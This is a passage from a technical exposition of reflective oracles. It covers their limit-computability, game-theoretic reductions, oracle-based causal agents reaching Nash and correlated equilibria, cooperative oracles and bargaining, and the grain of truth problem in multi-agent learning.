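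With a halting test, a program can estimate the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3. It takes the current guess from the tree search and writes a second program that looks for a later guess more than 1/3 away. If the halting test shows that the second program never stops, the current guess is within 1/3 of the limit. If the second program does stop, the first program moves on to the next guess. Because the guesses converge, it eventually reaches one for which the second program never stops.

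Let $T'$ be a machine that calculates, to within 1/3, the probability that $O$ answers 1 to the query $(T', 1/2)$, then outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The calculation is deterministic, so $T'$ always gives the same output, and $O$ must answer 1 with probability 0 or 1. An error of at most 1/3 is small enough to tell which. So $T'$ outputs 0 if $O$ answers 1, and 1 if $O$ answers 0, which makes the oracle's answer wrong in both cases.

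The liar $L$ causes no such trouble because its output depends on a random answer. $T'$ replaces that answer with a deterministic calculation, which leaves no consistent answer. The same reasoning shows that no reflective oracle is computable. If a program could estimate the oracle's answer probabilities, $T'$ could run that program instead of a halting test.

The narrower result on halting shows that no single halting test works with every reflective oracle. Its proof also shows that no halting test works with any limit-computable reflective oracle, so the oracles mentioned earlier that encode the halting problem can't be limit-computable.

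A halting oracle can compute the answer probabilities of a limit-computable reflective oracle, but the reflective oracle cannot be used to compute the halting oracle. The reflective oracle is therefore strictly weaker than the first oracle in the hierarchy described earlier, but it can still answer questions about machines that use it. No deterministic oracle allows the same self-reference for prediction. Kusum notes that the forecasts of the best predictor over the hypotheses such an oracle makes available can be computed only in the limit, even with access to the oracle.

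### What a guess without an error bound is worth

Leike and colleagues compare limit computation to an *anytime algorithm*, which can be stopped at any moment and still gives a preliminary answer. They suggest that their result could lead to practical methods, though the tree search itself gives little reason to expect this.

An answer can hold steady for a million levels of the search and still be completely wrong. For example, a machine might count to a million and then output 1, and the query about it at threshold 1/2 might be fifth on the list. For roughly the first million levels, the test places no requirement on this query, so the search may give it the value 0. Once the allowed number of steps is large enough for the machine to finish, the test requires the value 1. But from level 5 onwards the value can move by at most 1/32 in total, so the search has to go back to level 5 and rebuild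 everything after it, including its answers about unrelated machines.

The search is also hopelessly slow. Level 10 alone contains $1025^{10}$ partial oracles, or about $10^{30}$.

The theorem is better read as an upper bound on how uncomputable these oracles have to be. If a machine always halts and uses a limit-computable oracle, its output probabilities are also limit-computable. AIXI's actions are not limit-computable, so an idealised agent built on such an oracle is in this sense easier to compute than AIXI, even though it has to reason about agents as powerful as itself.

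### Turning queries into a game

The infinite search is unnecessary if only finitely many queries matter. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of $n$ queries that is *closed*, meaning that its machines call the oracle only on queries in the set, and *bounded*, meaning that no machine makes more than $B$ calls. They turn any such set into a game whose Nash equilibria give reflective answers, so any algorithm for finding equilibria also finds these answers. This method doesn't cover the bisection program that samples from a cutoff, because that program has no upper limit on its number of calls.

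In the game, every player chooses 0 or 1. Each query $(M_i, p_i)$ has one *main player*, whose probability of choosing 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Choosing 0 gives a payoff of $p_i$. Choosing 1 gives a payoff whose expected value is the probability that $M_i$ outputs 1. The main player therefore prefers 1 if that probability is above $p_i$, prefers 0 if it is below, and is indifferent if the two are equal, which exactly matches the conditions for a reflective oracle.

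A machine may make the same query several times and needs an independent answer each time, but the main player moves only once. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore give each main player $B$ *copy players*, whose moves answer the separate calls. The payoffs must make each copy player choose 1 with the same probability as its main player.

For this purpose, each copy player faces an *auxiliary player* in a variant of Matching Pennies. The copy player wins 1 if it makes the same choice as the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player wins 1 if its own choice matches the main player's and the copy player's choice does not. Suppose the main player chooses 1 with probability $q$ and the copy player with probability $c$. The auxiliary player then expects $c(1-q)$ from choosing 0 and $(1-c)q$ from choosing 1, and the difference is

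$$c(1-q) - (1-c)q = c - q$$

If $c$ were greater than $q$, the auxiliary player would always choose 0. The copy player would then do best by always choosing 0 as well, so $c$ would be 0, which is not greater than $q$. If $c$ were less than $q$, both would always choose 1, and $c$ would be 1, which is not less than $q$. So in equilibrium $c = q$.

Each query needs one main player, $B$ copy players and $B$ auxiliary players, so $n$ queries need $n(2B+1)$ players. The machine that asks about itself twice at threshold 1/2 and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1 has $n = 1$ and $B = 2$, so its game has five players. The main player gets 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 0 if both copy players choose 1, and 1 otherwise. If the main and copy players each choose 1 with probability $x$, the main player's expected payoff for choosing 1 is $1 - x^2$. This equals 1/2 at $x = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or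 about 0.707, which is the answer probability found earlier for this machine. Although the payoffs are rational, the equilibrium is irrational, so an algorithm that outputs fractions can only approximate it. The version of the machine that makes a thousand calls needs 2,001 players.

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. For any game with finitely many players, two actions each and rational payoffs, they construct a finite set of queries whose reflective answers form a Nash equilibrium. A fast general method for finding reflective answers would therefore also find equilibria of these games quickly. Finding reflective answers could still be harder than finding equilibria, because turning machines into payoffs requires going through every way a machine's oracle calls can turn out, and with $B$ calls there can be $2^B$ of them.

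### Oracles with a time limit

In *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, Alexander Appel (Diffractor on the Alignment Forum) asks whether an oracle could be restricted to questions about machines that run for a limited time. The obvious approach is to attach a number $n$ to each query and require the oracle to answer correctly about machines whose running time is polynomial in $n$.

Appel shows that machines can use oracle calls to get around this limit entirely. Let $R(n)$ simulate a very long-running program $A$ for $n$ steps and return its output if it has finished. If it hasn't, $R(n)$ queries the oracle about $R(2^n)$ and returns the answer. The number $2^n$ has only about $n$ binary digits, so each machine in the chain stays within its own limit. Starting from $n = 10$, the second machine simulates 1,024 steps and the third about $10^{308}$. With enough calls, the chain reaches the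 end of any program that halts. The oracle would then be the universal predictor from the start of this discussion, which no program can compute.

Appel solves this by imposing one limit on the whole chain. For some function $f$, the running time and the length of every query must stay within $f(n)$, where $n$ is the number at the start of the chain. If a machine breaks the limit, the oracle may answer anything. Only finitely many queries have length up to $f(n)$, so Appel concludes that consistent answers exist and that a program can compute them.

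A reader commented that this existence proof is not rigorous, but expected it to work. The game of Fallenstein and colleagues appears to fill the gap, because the set of queries is finite, a machine that runs for $f(n)$ steps can't make more than $f(n)$ calls, and one can fix the answer to any call outside the limit. But even with a limit of 20 steps and 20 bits per query, the resulting game has up to 2,097,151 queries and about 86 million players.

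These oracles are powerful for their size. Appel argues that, up to a constant factor in the limit, a machine with the oracle can solve in time $f(n)$ any problem that an ordinary machine can solve using $f(n)$ units of memory. Such a computation may take exponentially many steps. Appel compares the method to a long line of people working on one sheet of paper, where each does a little work and hands the sheet on. Here, each machine simulates a few steps and passes the intermediate state to the next through an oracle query. (The same reader found this proof unclear.)

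A second theorem covers problems where a correct guess is easy to check, such as finding values of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. Suppose the formula has 20 variables and a machine sets them by tossing coins. If at least one assignment works, the machine succeeds with probability at least $2^{-20}$, and if none does, it never succeeds. A single query at threshold $2^{-21}$ distinguishes the two cases, whereas random sampling might need a million attempts. Much of the oracle's power comes from being exact about such small probabilities. A fast way to compute the oracle would therefore also be a fast way to solve these problems. Appel calls the results very preliminary, says they took about two hours' work, and gives no upper bound on what the oracle can do.

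In *Bounded Oracle Induction*, Appel uses such an oracle to rebuild *logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by treating them as prices in a market. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. The method aims to set prices that no trader with limited computing time can exploit. In Appel's version, the market is a program that outputs random strings of bits. On each turn, it picks a trader at random, subject to a budget, and gets from that trader a condition that the true string should satisfy. It then samples from its own distribution, restricted to strings that meet the condition. This requires the program's own output probabilities, which it gets from the oracle by bisection.

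Appel states that no trader running in less than $f(t)$ steps on turn $t$ can exploit this market, and leaves the proof to a sequel, *Oracle Induction Proofs*. The oracle needs a much higher limit than the traders, of the order of

$$l^3 + t^3 l^2 + l f + f \log f$$

where $l$ is the number of bits under consideration on turn $t$. If traders have 1,000 steps on turn 10 and the market considers 100 bits, this comes to about 11 million steps, ignoring constant factors. It is also an open question whether the new market has all the useful properties of logical induction. The original proofs of two of them use traders that can lose more than a dollar in one turn, which Appel's version doesn't allow. Appel conjectures that more cautious traders would do.

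The oracle's answers are exact even when the machines have a time limit. *Towards Reflection with Relative Optimal Predictor Schemes* considers bounded analogues of reflective oracles and rejects them as too strong for studying logical uncertainty, because they leave no uncertainty about problems that take exponential time. Optimal predictors instead have limited computing power themselves and can make some errors.

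## Choosing actions by asking a reflective oracle

A reflective oracle predicts what machines will output, so Fallenstein and colleagues turn an agent's choice between two actions into a prediction. They build a machine that outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 is better than action 0. The agent asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

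### One agent, one query

The *world program* $W$ is a probabilistic oracle machine that runs the whole environment, including the agent's program $A$, and returns a description of what happened. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, $W$ first draws a hypothesis from the agent's prior and then runs it. In the paper's example, the world pays 20 dollars if $A$ outputs 0 and 15 dollars if $A$ outputs 1.

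The agent also needs a *counterfactual program* $W_A$, which takes an action $a$ and returns what would happen if the agent took it. Here $W_A(0)$ returns 20 dollars and $W_A(1)$ returns 15. The only formal requirement is that

$$W^O = W_A^O(A^O)$$

In other words, the counterfactual program must reproduce the actual world when its input is the action the agent actually takes.

A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a rational value between 0 and 1. The agent could try to estimate the value of each action by running $W_A(0)$ and $W_A(1)$ many times. But if the environment contains other agents that do the same, their simulations contain one another and may never finish. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a machine $E$ that runs each counterfactual once and then flips a biased coin. If $U_1$ and $U_0$ are the utilities of the outcomes that the two runs return, then

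$$E^O = \text{flip}\left(\frac{1 + U_1 - U_0}{2}\right)$$

Here $\text{flip}(r)$ returns 1 with probability $r$ and 0 otherwise. The difference between two utilities lies between $-1$ and 1, so adding 1 and halving turns it into a probability. The agent is a single oracle call, $A^O = O(E, 1/2)$.

To see that this agent maximises expected utility, average over all the randomness in the two simulations:

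$$\mathbb{P}(E^O = 1) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[U_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_0]}{2}$$

The probability that $E$ outputs 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. A reflective oracle must then answer 1, so the agent takes action 1. If action 0 is better, the probability is below one half and the oracle must answer 0. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer anything, and either action is optimal. Conversely, if the agent always takes a best action, the oracle's answers to $(E, 1/2)$ satisfy both conditions for reflectivity.

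Suppose 20 dollars has utility 1 and 15 dollars has utility 3/4. Then $E$ outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets 20 dollars. Even if the expected utilities differed by only a millionth, the oracle would answer correctly in one call, whereas detecting the difference by running $E$ repeatedly would take about a trillion runs.

An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

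### Several agents in one world

The same construction works when the world contains other agents. The world program is then $F(A_1, \ldots, A_n)$, and the counterfactual program for agent $i$ replaces that agent's output with $a_i$ and runs the other agents as usual. Each agent $i$ has its own machine $E_i$ and outputs $A_i^O = O(E_i, 1/2)$.

The infinite regress doesn't return, because when $E_1$ runs $A_2$, $A_2$ only asks the oracle about $E_2$ and stops. Each agent's source code refers to the others, which quining allows, but no agent has to simulate another agent's simulation.

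Let $s_i$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to agent $i$'s query. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the strategies $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all $n$ queries. In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the others' strategies. By the single-agent result, the oracle is reflective on $(E_i, 1/2)$ exactly when $s_i$ meets this condition, because $E_i$ runs the other agents with the same answer probabilities they have in the real world.

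Oracle calls are independent, so when $E_1$ runs $A_2$, the simulated agent may get a different answer from the one the real $A_2$ gets. Agent 1 therefore responds to the probabilities of agent 2's moves rather than the move itself. The agents' final moves are also independent, as Nash's definition assumes.

Every Nash equilibrium of such a game occurs under some reflective oracle. For any given equilibrium, there is an oracle that answers the agents' queries with the equilibrium's probabilities and is reflective on all other queries. The theorem then implies that this oracle is also reflective on the agents' queries.

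Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to games with many rounds. An agent with the oracle can estimate each action's long-run value to any finite precision, but such estimates can't confirm that two actions are exactly tied. So the agent again encodes the difference in value in a machine and queries the oracle about that machine at threshold 1/2. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each agent plays optimally after every possible history, including histories with probability zero.

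### An uneven game of Matching Pennies

In ordinary Matching Pennies, both players toss fair coins. A version with uneven payoffs shows more clearly how the oracle's answers depend on them. We code heads as 1 and tails as 0. The matcher gets 1 if both coins show heads, 1/2 if both show tails, and 0 otherwise. The other player gets 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match.

Let $x$ be the probability that the matcher shows heads and $y$ the probability that the other player does. The matcher expects $y$ from heads and $(1-y)/2$ from tails. The other player expects $1-x$ from heads and $x$ from tails. Putting these into the formula for $E$ gives

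$$\mathbb{P}(E_1^O = 1) = \frac{3y+1}{4}, \qquad \mathbb{P}(E_2^O = 1) = 1 - x$$

where $E_1$ belongs to the matcher.

Suppose the oracle always answers 1 to the matcher, who then shows heads, so $x = 1$. Then $E_2$ never outputs 1, so the oracle must always answer 0 to the other player, which makes $y = 0$. But then $E_1$ outputs 1 with probability only 1/4, so the oracle must answer 0 to the matcher, contradicting $x = 1$. Starting from $x = 0$ leads to $y = 1$ and then to $x = 1$, which is also a contradiction.

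Any $x$ above 1/2 fails in the same way as $x = 1$, and any $x$ below 1/2 fails in the same way as $x = 0$, so $x = 1/2$. Since the oracle randomises on the matcher's query, $E_1$ must output 1 with probability 1/2, and solving $(3y+1)/4 = 1/2$ gives $y = 1/3$. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 to the matcher with probability 1/2 and to the other player with probability 1/3. The matcher's average payoff is 1/3, and the other player's is 1/2.

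When $x = 1/2$, the other player does equally well with any $y$, so it has no reason of its own to show heads a third of the time. The value 1/3 keeps the *matcher* indifferent. Critics of mixed strategies have long found it puzzling that an indifferent player would choose exactly the odds the equilibrium needs. Here the agent follows the oracle's answer rather than choosing the odds, and only one pair of answer probabilities is consistent.

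Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to *self-ratification*, a condition that Joyce and Gibbard discuss as an addition to causal decision theory. An action is self-ratifying if it still has the best causal consequences once the agent takes into account the evidence that it is taking that action. Against an accurate predictor in ordinary Matching Pennies, showing heads fails this test because the predictor would show tails, but tossing a fair coin passes.

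### The agents don't choose the equilibrium

Many games have several equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will play. Suppose two agents each get 1 if both choose action 1, 1/2 if both choose action 0, and 0 otherwise. If the other agent chooses 1 with probability $y$, action 1 is worth $y$ and action 0 is worth $(1-y)/2$. These are the matcher's values again, so each agent's machine outputs 1 with probability $(3y+1)/4$.

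Three answers are consistent. The oracle may answer 1 to both agents, in which case each gets 1, or 0 to both, in which case each gets 1/2. It may also answer 1 to each with probability 1/3, in which case the agents miscoordinate so often that each gets only 1/3 on average.

If the oracle returns 0 to both agents, each correctly predicts that the other will choose 0, and choosing 0 is its best response. Both would prefer to choose 1 together, but neither can bring this about because their programs cannot select a different oracle.

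A defender can reply that this is a problem with Nash equilibrium, which the 2015 paper sets out to explain, not improve. The defender can add that classical theory doesn't explain how two players who know all three equilibria settle on the same one, since each still has to guess which one the other has in mind. Agents who share an oracle always end up in the same equilibrium, but that gives no reason to expect it to be a good one.

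### Every agent needs the same oracle

The agreement depends on the agents using the same oracle. Suppose the first agent in the coordination game uses an oracle that answers 1 to both queries, while the second uses one that answers 0 to both. Both oracles are reflective, since each is right about machines that use that oracle. But each one predicts what the other agent would do if it used the same oracle, which it doesn't. The first agent therefore chooses 1, the second chooses 0, and both get nothing.

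Fallenstein and colleagues make the shared oracle part of physics by assuming that a machine with access to the agent's oracle can compute the world's laws. The world could be, for example, a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule) whose rule calls the oracle. Two agents then share an oracle for the same reason they share gravity. When a game has only one equilibrium, it makes no difference whether the players share an oracle. In the uneven Matching Pennies, any two reflective oracles give the same probabilities.

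Assuming a shared oracle is far from harmless in the coordination game, where only the oracle coordinates the players' actions. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their own result, in which players learn one another's strategies, makes Nash equilibria natural only insofar as it is natural to give the players a common reflective oracle. Limit-computability helps a little, because two agents who ran the tree search of Leike and colleagues on the same list of queries would approach the same oracle, but they would first have to agree on the list and the order of search.

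### Where the counterfactual program comes from

The most serious difficulty is that the theory takes the program $W_A$ as given. According to Demski and Garrabrant, one of the basic obstacles for embedded agents is that their environment is not a function they can optimise. $W_A$ is such a function, since it specifies what each action leads to, and the construction does not explain how an agent inside $W$ could work this out.

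The requirement $W^O = W_A^O(A^O)$ is weak because it concerns only the action the agent takes. In the world that pays 20 dollars for action 0 and 15 for action 1, suppose the agent's counterfactual program wrongly returns 0 dollars for action 0 and correctly returns 15 for action 1. The agent takes action 1 and gets 15 dollars, which matches the program's output. The requirement holds and the oracle is reflective, but the agent gets 5 dollars less than it could have, and it can't discover the error because it doesn't take action 0.

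A natural fix is to require $W_A$ to follow the usual causal recipe and replace only the output of the agent's decision-making component. This rules out the mistaken program above. But although the agents treat their opponents as ordinary parts of the environment, which was the aim of the paper, someone still has to identify each agent's own decision-making component by hand.

The choice of what to replace can also decide the outcome, as it does in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. Let a lone defector get 1, two cooperators 2/3 each, two defectors 1/3 each, and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that cooperates with probability $p$ against one that cooperates with probability $q$ then expects

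$$\frac{1 - p + 2q}{3}$$

Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1/3 whatever the other does. With cooperation coded as 1, $E$ therefore outputs 1 with probability $(-1/3+1)/2 = 1/3$. Every reflective oracle must answer 0, so both agents defect and get 1/3 each. They defect even though they run the same code, because the counterfactual program changes only one agent's output.

Now suppose the counterfactual program replaces the output of *both* copies, on the grounds that they are one program running in two places. Cooperating is then worth 2/3 and defecting 1/3, so $E$ outputs 1 with probability 2/3, the oracle answers 1, and both agents cooperate. This program satisfies the formal requirement too, and the theorem that the agent maximises expected utility applies to it unchanged. A causal theorist will say that it misdescribes the causal facts, since neither agent's signal reaches the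 other. That may be right, but it is an argument about how to write $W_A$, and the oracle has no bearing on it. (Evidential agents can also cooperate here, without any change to the causal story.)

### Agents that match each other

No oracle can make the causal agents cooperate in this game, because mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium. To reach a better outcome, the agents have to follow a different rule. One candidate is for each agent to query the oracle about its opponent and cooperate with the same probability as the opponent. If both agents do this, the only condition is $p = q$, so any shared probability of cooperation from 0 to 1 is consistent.

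An agent called NicerBot removes this freedom by cooperating with a probability some small $\varepsilon$ higher than it expects from its opponent, up to a maximum of 1. Two NicerBots can't both cooperate with probability 0.5, since each would then have to cooperate with probability $0.5 + \varepsilon$. The only consistent value is 1, whichever reflective oracle they use.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* notes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself, because an opponent can cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and still get full cooperation in return. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, this opponent gets about 0.677 and NicerBot about 0.647, compared with 0.667 each if both cooperated fully. The difference is small, but a player who could choose its own program would not choose NicerBot against NicerBot. Earlier agents built on formal proof had a neater way to cooperate. Each cooperated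 if it could prove that the other would, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that two such agents find the proofs. Researchers lost this method when they moved from proofs to probabilistic predictions.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, suggests keeping the exact matching rule and choosing a better oracle. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle selected, roughly, so that its fixed point is Pareto optimal: no other fixed point would make one agent better off without making another worse off. For two agents that match each other exactly, this selects $p = q = 1$. The oracle's answers must still be accurate, and the agents still follow their source code, so the selection matters only when there are several fixed points. It would give the causal agents the better equilibrium in the coordination game but change nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they have only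 one equilibrium.

### Bargaining over what is fair

The next post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series turns this idea into a general bargaining procedure. Each player has a utility function and a *fair set*, which contains the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, the player must have at least one fair response. Its fair responses must form a convex set, and the mapping from the others' behaviour to those responses must have the closed graph that Kakutani's theorem requires.

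Under these conditions, some outcomes belong to every player's fair set, because they are the fixed points of the players' combined response rules. These outcomes form a compact set, so one can maximise the first player's utility over it, then maximise the second player's utility among the outcomes that remain, and so on. The result is Pareto optimal among the mutually fair outcomes. The procedure may select any such optimum.

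In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player feels exploited if the other gets more. The first player's fair set is then $p \leq q$ and the second's is $q \leq p$. They overlap where $p = q$, and the optimum is full cooperation.

The players may also disagree about what is fair. Suppose each thinks that it should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 0.7 and the other 0.6. If both insisted on exactly this split, they could not reach an agreement. Instead, each accepts less than 0.7, but for every unit it falls short, it requires the other to get 0.1 units less than 0.6. The other player therefore does best by agreeing to the original split. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the two payoffs, the conditions are

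$$u_2 \leq 0.6 - 0.1(0.7 - u_1), \qquad u_1 \leq 0.6 - 0.1(0.7 - u_2)$$

The unique optimum is where both hold with equality, at $u_1 = u_2 \approx 0.589$. Both players then cooperate with probability 23/30. Because they disagree, each gets about 0.08 less than under full cooperation, but much more than the 1/3 they would get from mutual defection. Garrabrant stresses that the procedure does not explain each player's idea of fairness.

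The procedure gives no definite answer against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. Such an opponent regards any outcome in which it cooperates as fair, so the first player's condition $p \leq q$ is always true. Every $p$ from 0 to 1 is also Pareto optimal, because any change in $p$ that helps one player hurts the other. The first player may therefore cooperate even though it could exploit the opponent at no risk.

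The same issue comes up in work that replaces the oracle with simulation. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses how to avoid cooperating with an unconditional cooperator. The basic program in this work, a close relative of NicerBot, cooperates outright with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the move. The outright cooperation ensures that the chain of simulations ends. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, two copies run about 100 nested programs on average before one cooperates outright, and that move is then copied back up the chain.

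### Spectators and chains of players

Pareto optimality stops being a useful criterion if the procedure has to respect everyone's preferences. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma has a spectator who takes no actions and whose utility is minus the sum of the players' utilities. Any change that helps both players hurts the spectator, so every outcome is Pareto optimal and the procedure may select mutual defection. Garrabrant notes that this problem affects every game, because an oracle serves all machines at once and for each utility function there is a machine with the opposite one.

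The solution in *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* is to keep track of who depends on whom. A player depends on another if the other's actions affect its utility or its fair set, directly or through a chain of such links. A *stratified* Pareto improvement for a player must satisfy three conditions:

- The player itself is better off.
- No player that it depends on is worse off.
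- Only players that depend on it change their behaviour.

The two prisoners depend on each other but not on the spectator, so moving from $p = q = 1/2$ to full cooperation is a stratified improvement, and the spectator can't block it. With finitely many players, there is always an outcome that has no stratified improvement. We can find one by starting with a group whose members depend on no one outside it, choosing a Pareto optimum for that group, holding its behaviour fixed, and repeating with the remaining players.

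With infinitely many players, there may be no group to start from. The post gives an example with a player for every integer, positive and negative. Player $i$ outputs 1 with probability $r_i$ and wants this probability to be as high as possible. It considers an outcome fair if $r_i$ is half of $r_{i-1}$, or if $r_{i-1}$ is zero. In a fair outcome, either everyone has probability zero, or there is a first player with a positive probability and each later player has half the probability of the one before. But the player just before the first could have had probability 1, which would be a stratified improvement because that player doesn't depend on anyone after it. So every fair outcome has a stratified improvement.

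The post therefore uses the weaker notion of *almost* stratified optima, which are limits of outcomes that are optimal for each player, and proves that these always exist. In the example, the outcome in which everyone has zero qualifies, even though almost any change would help someone. The post defends this by arguing that the players can respond to each other only continuously, so an optimality condition should also tolerate arbitrarily small changes.

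A reader raised an objection that applies to finite games too. If the spectator can give a bonus of $10^{-10}$ to whichever prisoner it likes, then everyone depends on everyone, the game is still zero-sum, and mutual defection is acceptable again. This negligible influence gives the spectator a full veto. Garrabrant agreed and said he and his collaborators had not worked out how to handle this. His introduction had already called the notion of dependency clunky.

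### From fair outcomes back to oracles

These proofs concern outcomes of games, but a cooperative oracle has to be a table of answers. Garrabrant planned to connect the two in a later post but stopped the series in favour of a formal paper by a coauthor. Some years later, a reader who could not find the paper asked him about it. He said only that he did not intend to return to the subject, and referred the reader to Diffractor.

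*Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* (2018) reports partial success. The existence proof carries over to tables of answers. The remaining step, finding an oracle that makes the players reach a particular fair outcome, works only if each player's strategy changes continuously with the others' strategies. Best responses in Matching Pennies don't meet this condition, because they jump between heads and tails when the opponent's probability of playing heads crosses one half.

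Different oracles can answer a borderline query with different probabilities, but the post shows by example that this freedom at ties does not always fill in the jump. One player tosses a fair coin. The other asks the oracle whether the coin player outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the answer is 0, it plays move 3. If the answer is 1, it asks again and plays move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $x$, the three moves have probabilities $x^2$, $x(1-x)$ and $1-x$. Averaging the responses for $x = 1/2$ and $x = 1$ gives 62.5, 12.5 and 25 per cent, and no value of $x$ produces that combination. The set of responses is therefore not convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

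The causal agents of 2015 avoid this problem because each calls the oracle only once. When such an agent is indifferent, the oracle can give its action any probability, so every best response is possible. Every Nash equilibrium therefore has a corresponding oracle, including the best equilibrium in the coordination game.

### Correlated answers

Jessica Taylor's *A Correlated Analogue of Reflective Oracles* changes the oracle in another way, by letting its answers to different agents depend on each other. This corresponds to a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator randomly draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player its own action, and no player can gain by disobeying.

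Taylor's motivation is mathematical. The truth-teller $T$ has only three consistent answer probabilities, so the set of reflective oracles is not convex, and in general one can't choose an oracle that varies continuously as the machines change. This makes it hard to analyse an agent whose policy affects which oracle results. Correlated equilibria, by contrast, form a convex set.

In Taylor's version, a complete table of definite answers is drawn at random from a probability distribution $D$. An agent asks which of its actions has the highest expected utility, given the distribution of answers to the other agents. $D$ is reflective if every answer that occurs with positive probability is correct *conditional on its being the answer*. Taylor proves that reflective distributions exist, that any mixture of two of them is also reflective, and that for agents playing a game they correspond exactly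 to the correlated equilibria.

In the coordination game, for instance, the distribution can give both agents the answer 1 half the time and the answer 0 the other half. An agent that gets the answer 1 can infer that the other got 1 as well, so following the answer is best. Each agent's average payoff is 3/4. This is only an average of two Nash equilibria, but in other games correlation can produce outcomes that no such average can.

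In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose also that the distribution picks each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying instead of 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, and expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. Each driver gets 5 on average, for a total of 10. The game's Nash equilibria give a total of at most $9\tfrac{1}{3}$, so no mixture of those equilibria can match this.

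Correlation doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever an agent learns from its answer, defecting is still better by 1/3.

Taylor's oracles are also much more limited than ordinary reflective oracles. They handle only finitely many machines, all of which must provably halt, and a query may not depend on the distribution of its own answer. That last restriction rules out both liars and truth-tellers. An agent's query satisfies the restriction because the agent considers each of its actions in turn instead of predicting which one it will take. But the answers may be much easier to compute. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for approximating correlated equilibria, and Taylor conjectures that they also exist for approximating reflective distributions over a finite set of queries.

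## Learning agents whose hypotheses include agents like themselves

The causal agents of the previous section start with a program for the whole world, including their opponents. An agent that must learn how its opponents behave needs a list of strategies they might be following. If the opponents are learners of the same kind, their strategies depend on their own lists, so the list must contain the strategies that are optimal for players who use it. Finding a large list with this property is the *grain of truth problem*.

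### The grain of truth problem

The problem comes from a 1993 theorem by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players who repeatedly play the same game. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, holds separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy, and plays a best response to those beliefs. The theorem also requires that every event with positive probability under the actual strategies has positive probability under each player's beliefs. This condition holds if each player gives its opponents' actual strategies positive prior probability.

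Kalai and Lehrer prove that such players learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. In an *$\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own strategy. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1, there is a round after which the players' moves have nearly the same probabilities as in some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The players don't aim for equilibrium or need to know one another's payoffs.

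The theorem doesn't show that players can all hold such beliefs at once. Wyeth and colleagues define what is missing. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a countable class of strategies and $\mathcal{G}$ a class of games. Take any game from $\mathcal{G}$ and any strategies from $\mathcal{P}$ for everyone except player $i$. Together they form the environment $\sigma_i$ that player $i$ faces. Let $\xi_i$ stand for player $i$'s beliefs about its environment, and $\pi^*_{\xi_i}$ for a strategy that is optimal under those beliefs. The classes contain a grain of truth if, for every player and every such choice,

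$$\sigma_i \ll \xi_i \quad\text{and}\quad \pi^*_{\xi_i} \in \mathcal{P}$$

The symbol $\ll$ stands for the condition on events above, that the beliefs rule out nothing that can happen. A stronger version of the property requires player $i$'s list to include $\sigma_i$ itself with positive weight.

Very small classes can meet both conditions. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the strategies of a single Nash equilibrium, every player is certain of the others' actual strategies from the start and has nothing to learn. The class of all strategies fails because it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to every member.

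Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with *grim trigger* strategies. The strategy $g_t$ cooperates until round $t$ and then defects forever, but if anyone defects earlier, it defects forever from the next round. The strategy $g_\infty$ never defects first. After any defection, every strategy in the class keeps defecting, so the best response is to defect too. Before any defection, a player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. Each choice corresponds to a strategy in the class, so the class contains an optimal strategy for any prior over it.

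For example, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0, and that each round counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. A player who is certain that its opponent follows $g_{50}$ does best with $g_{49}$, which defects one round earlier. Two players with beliefs of this kind either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

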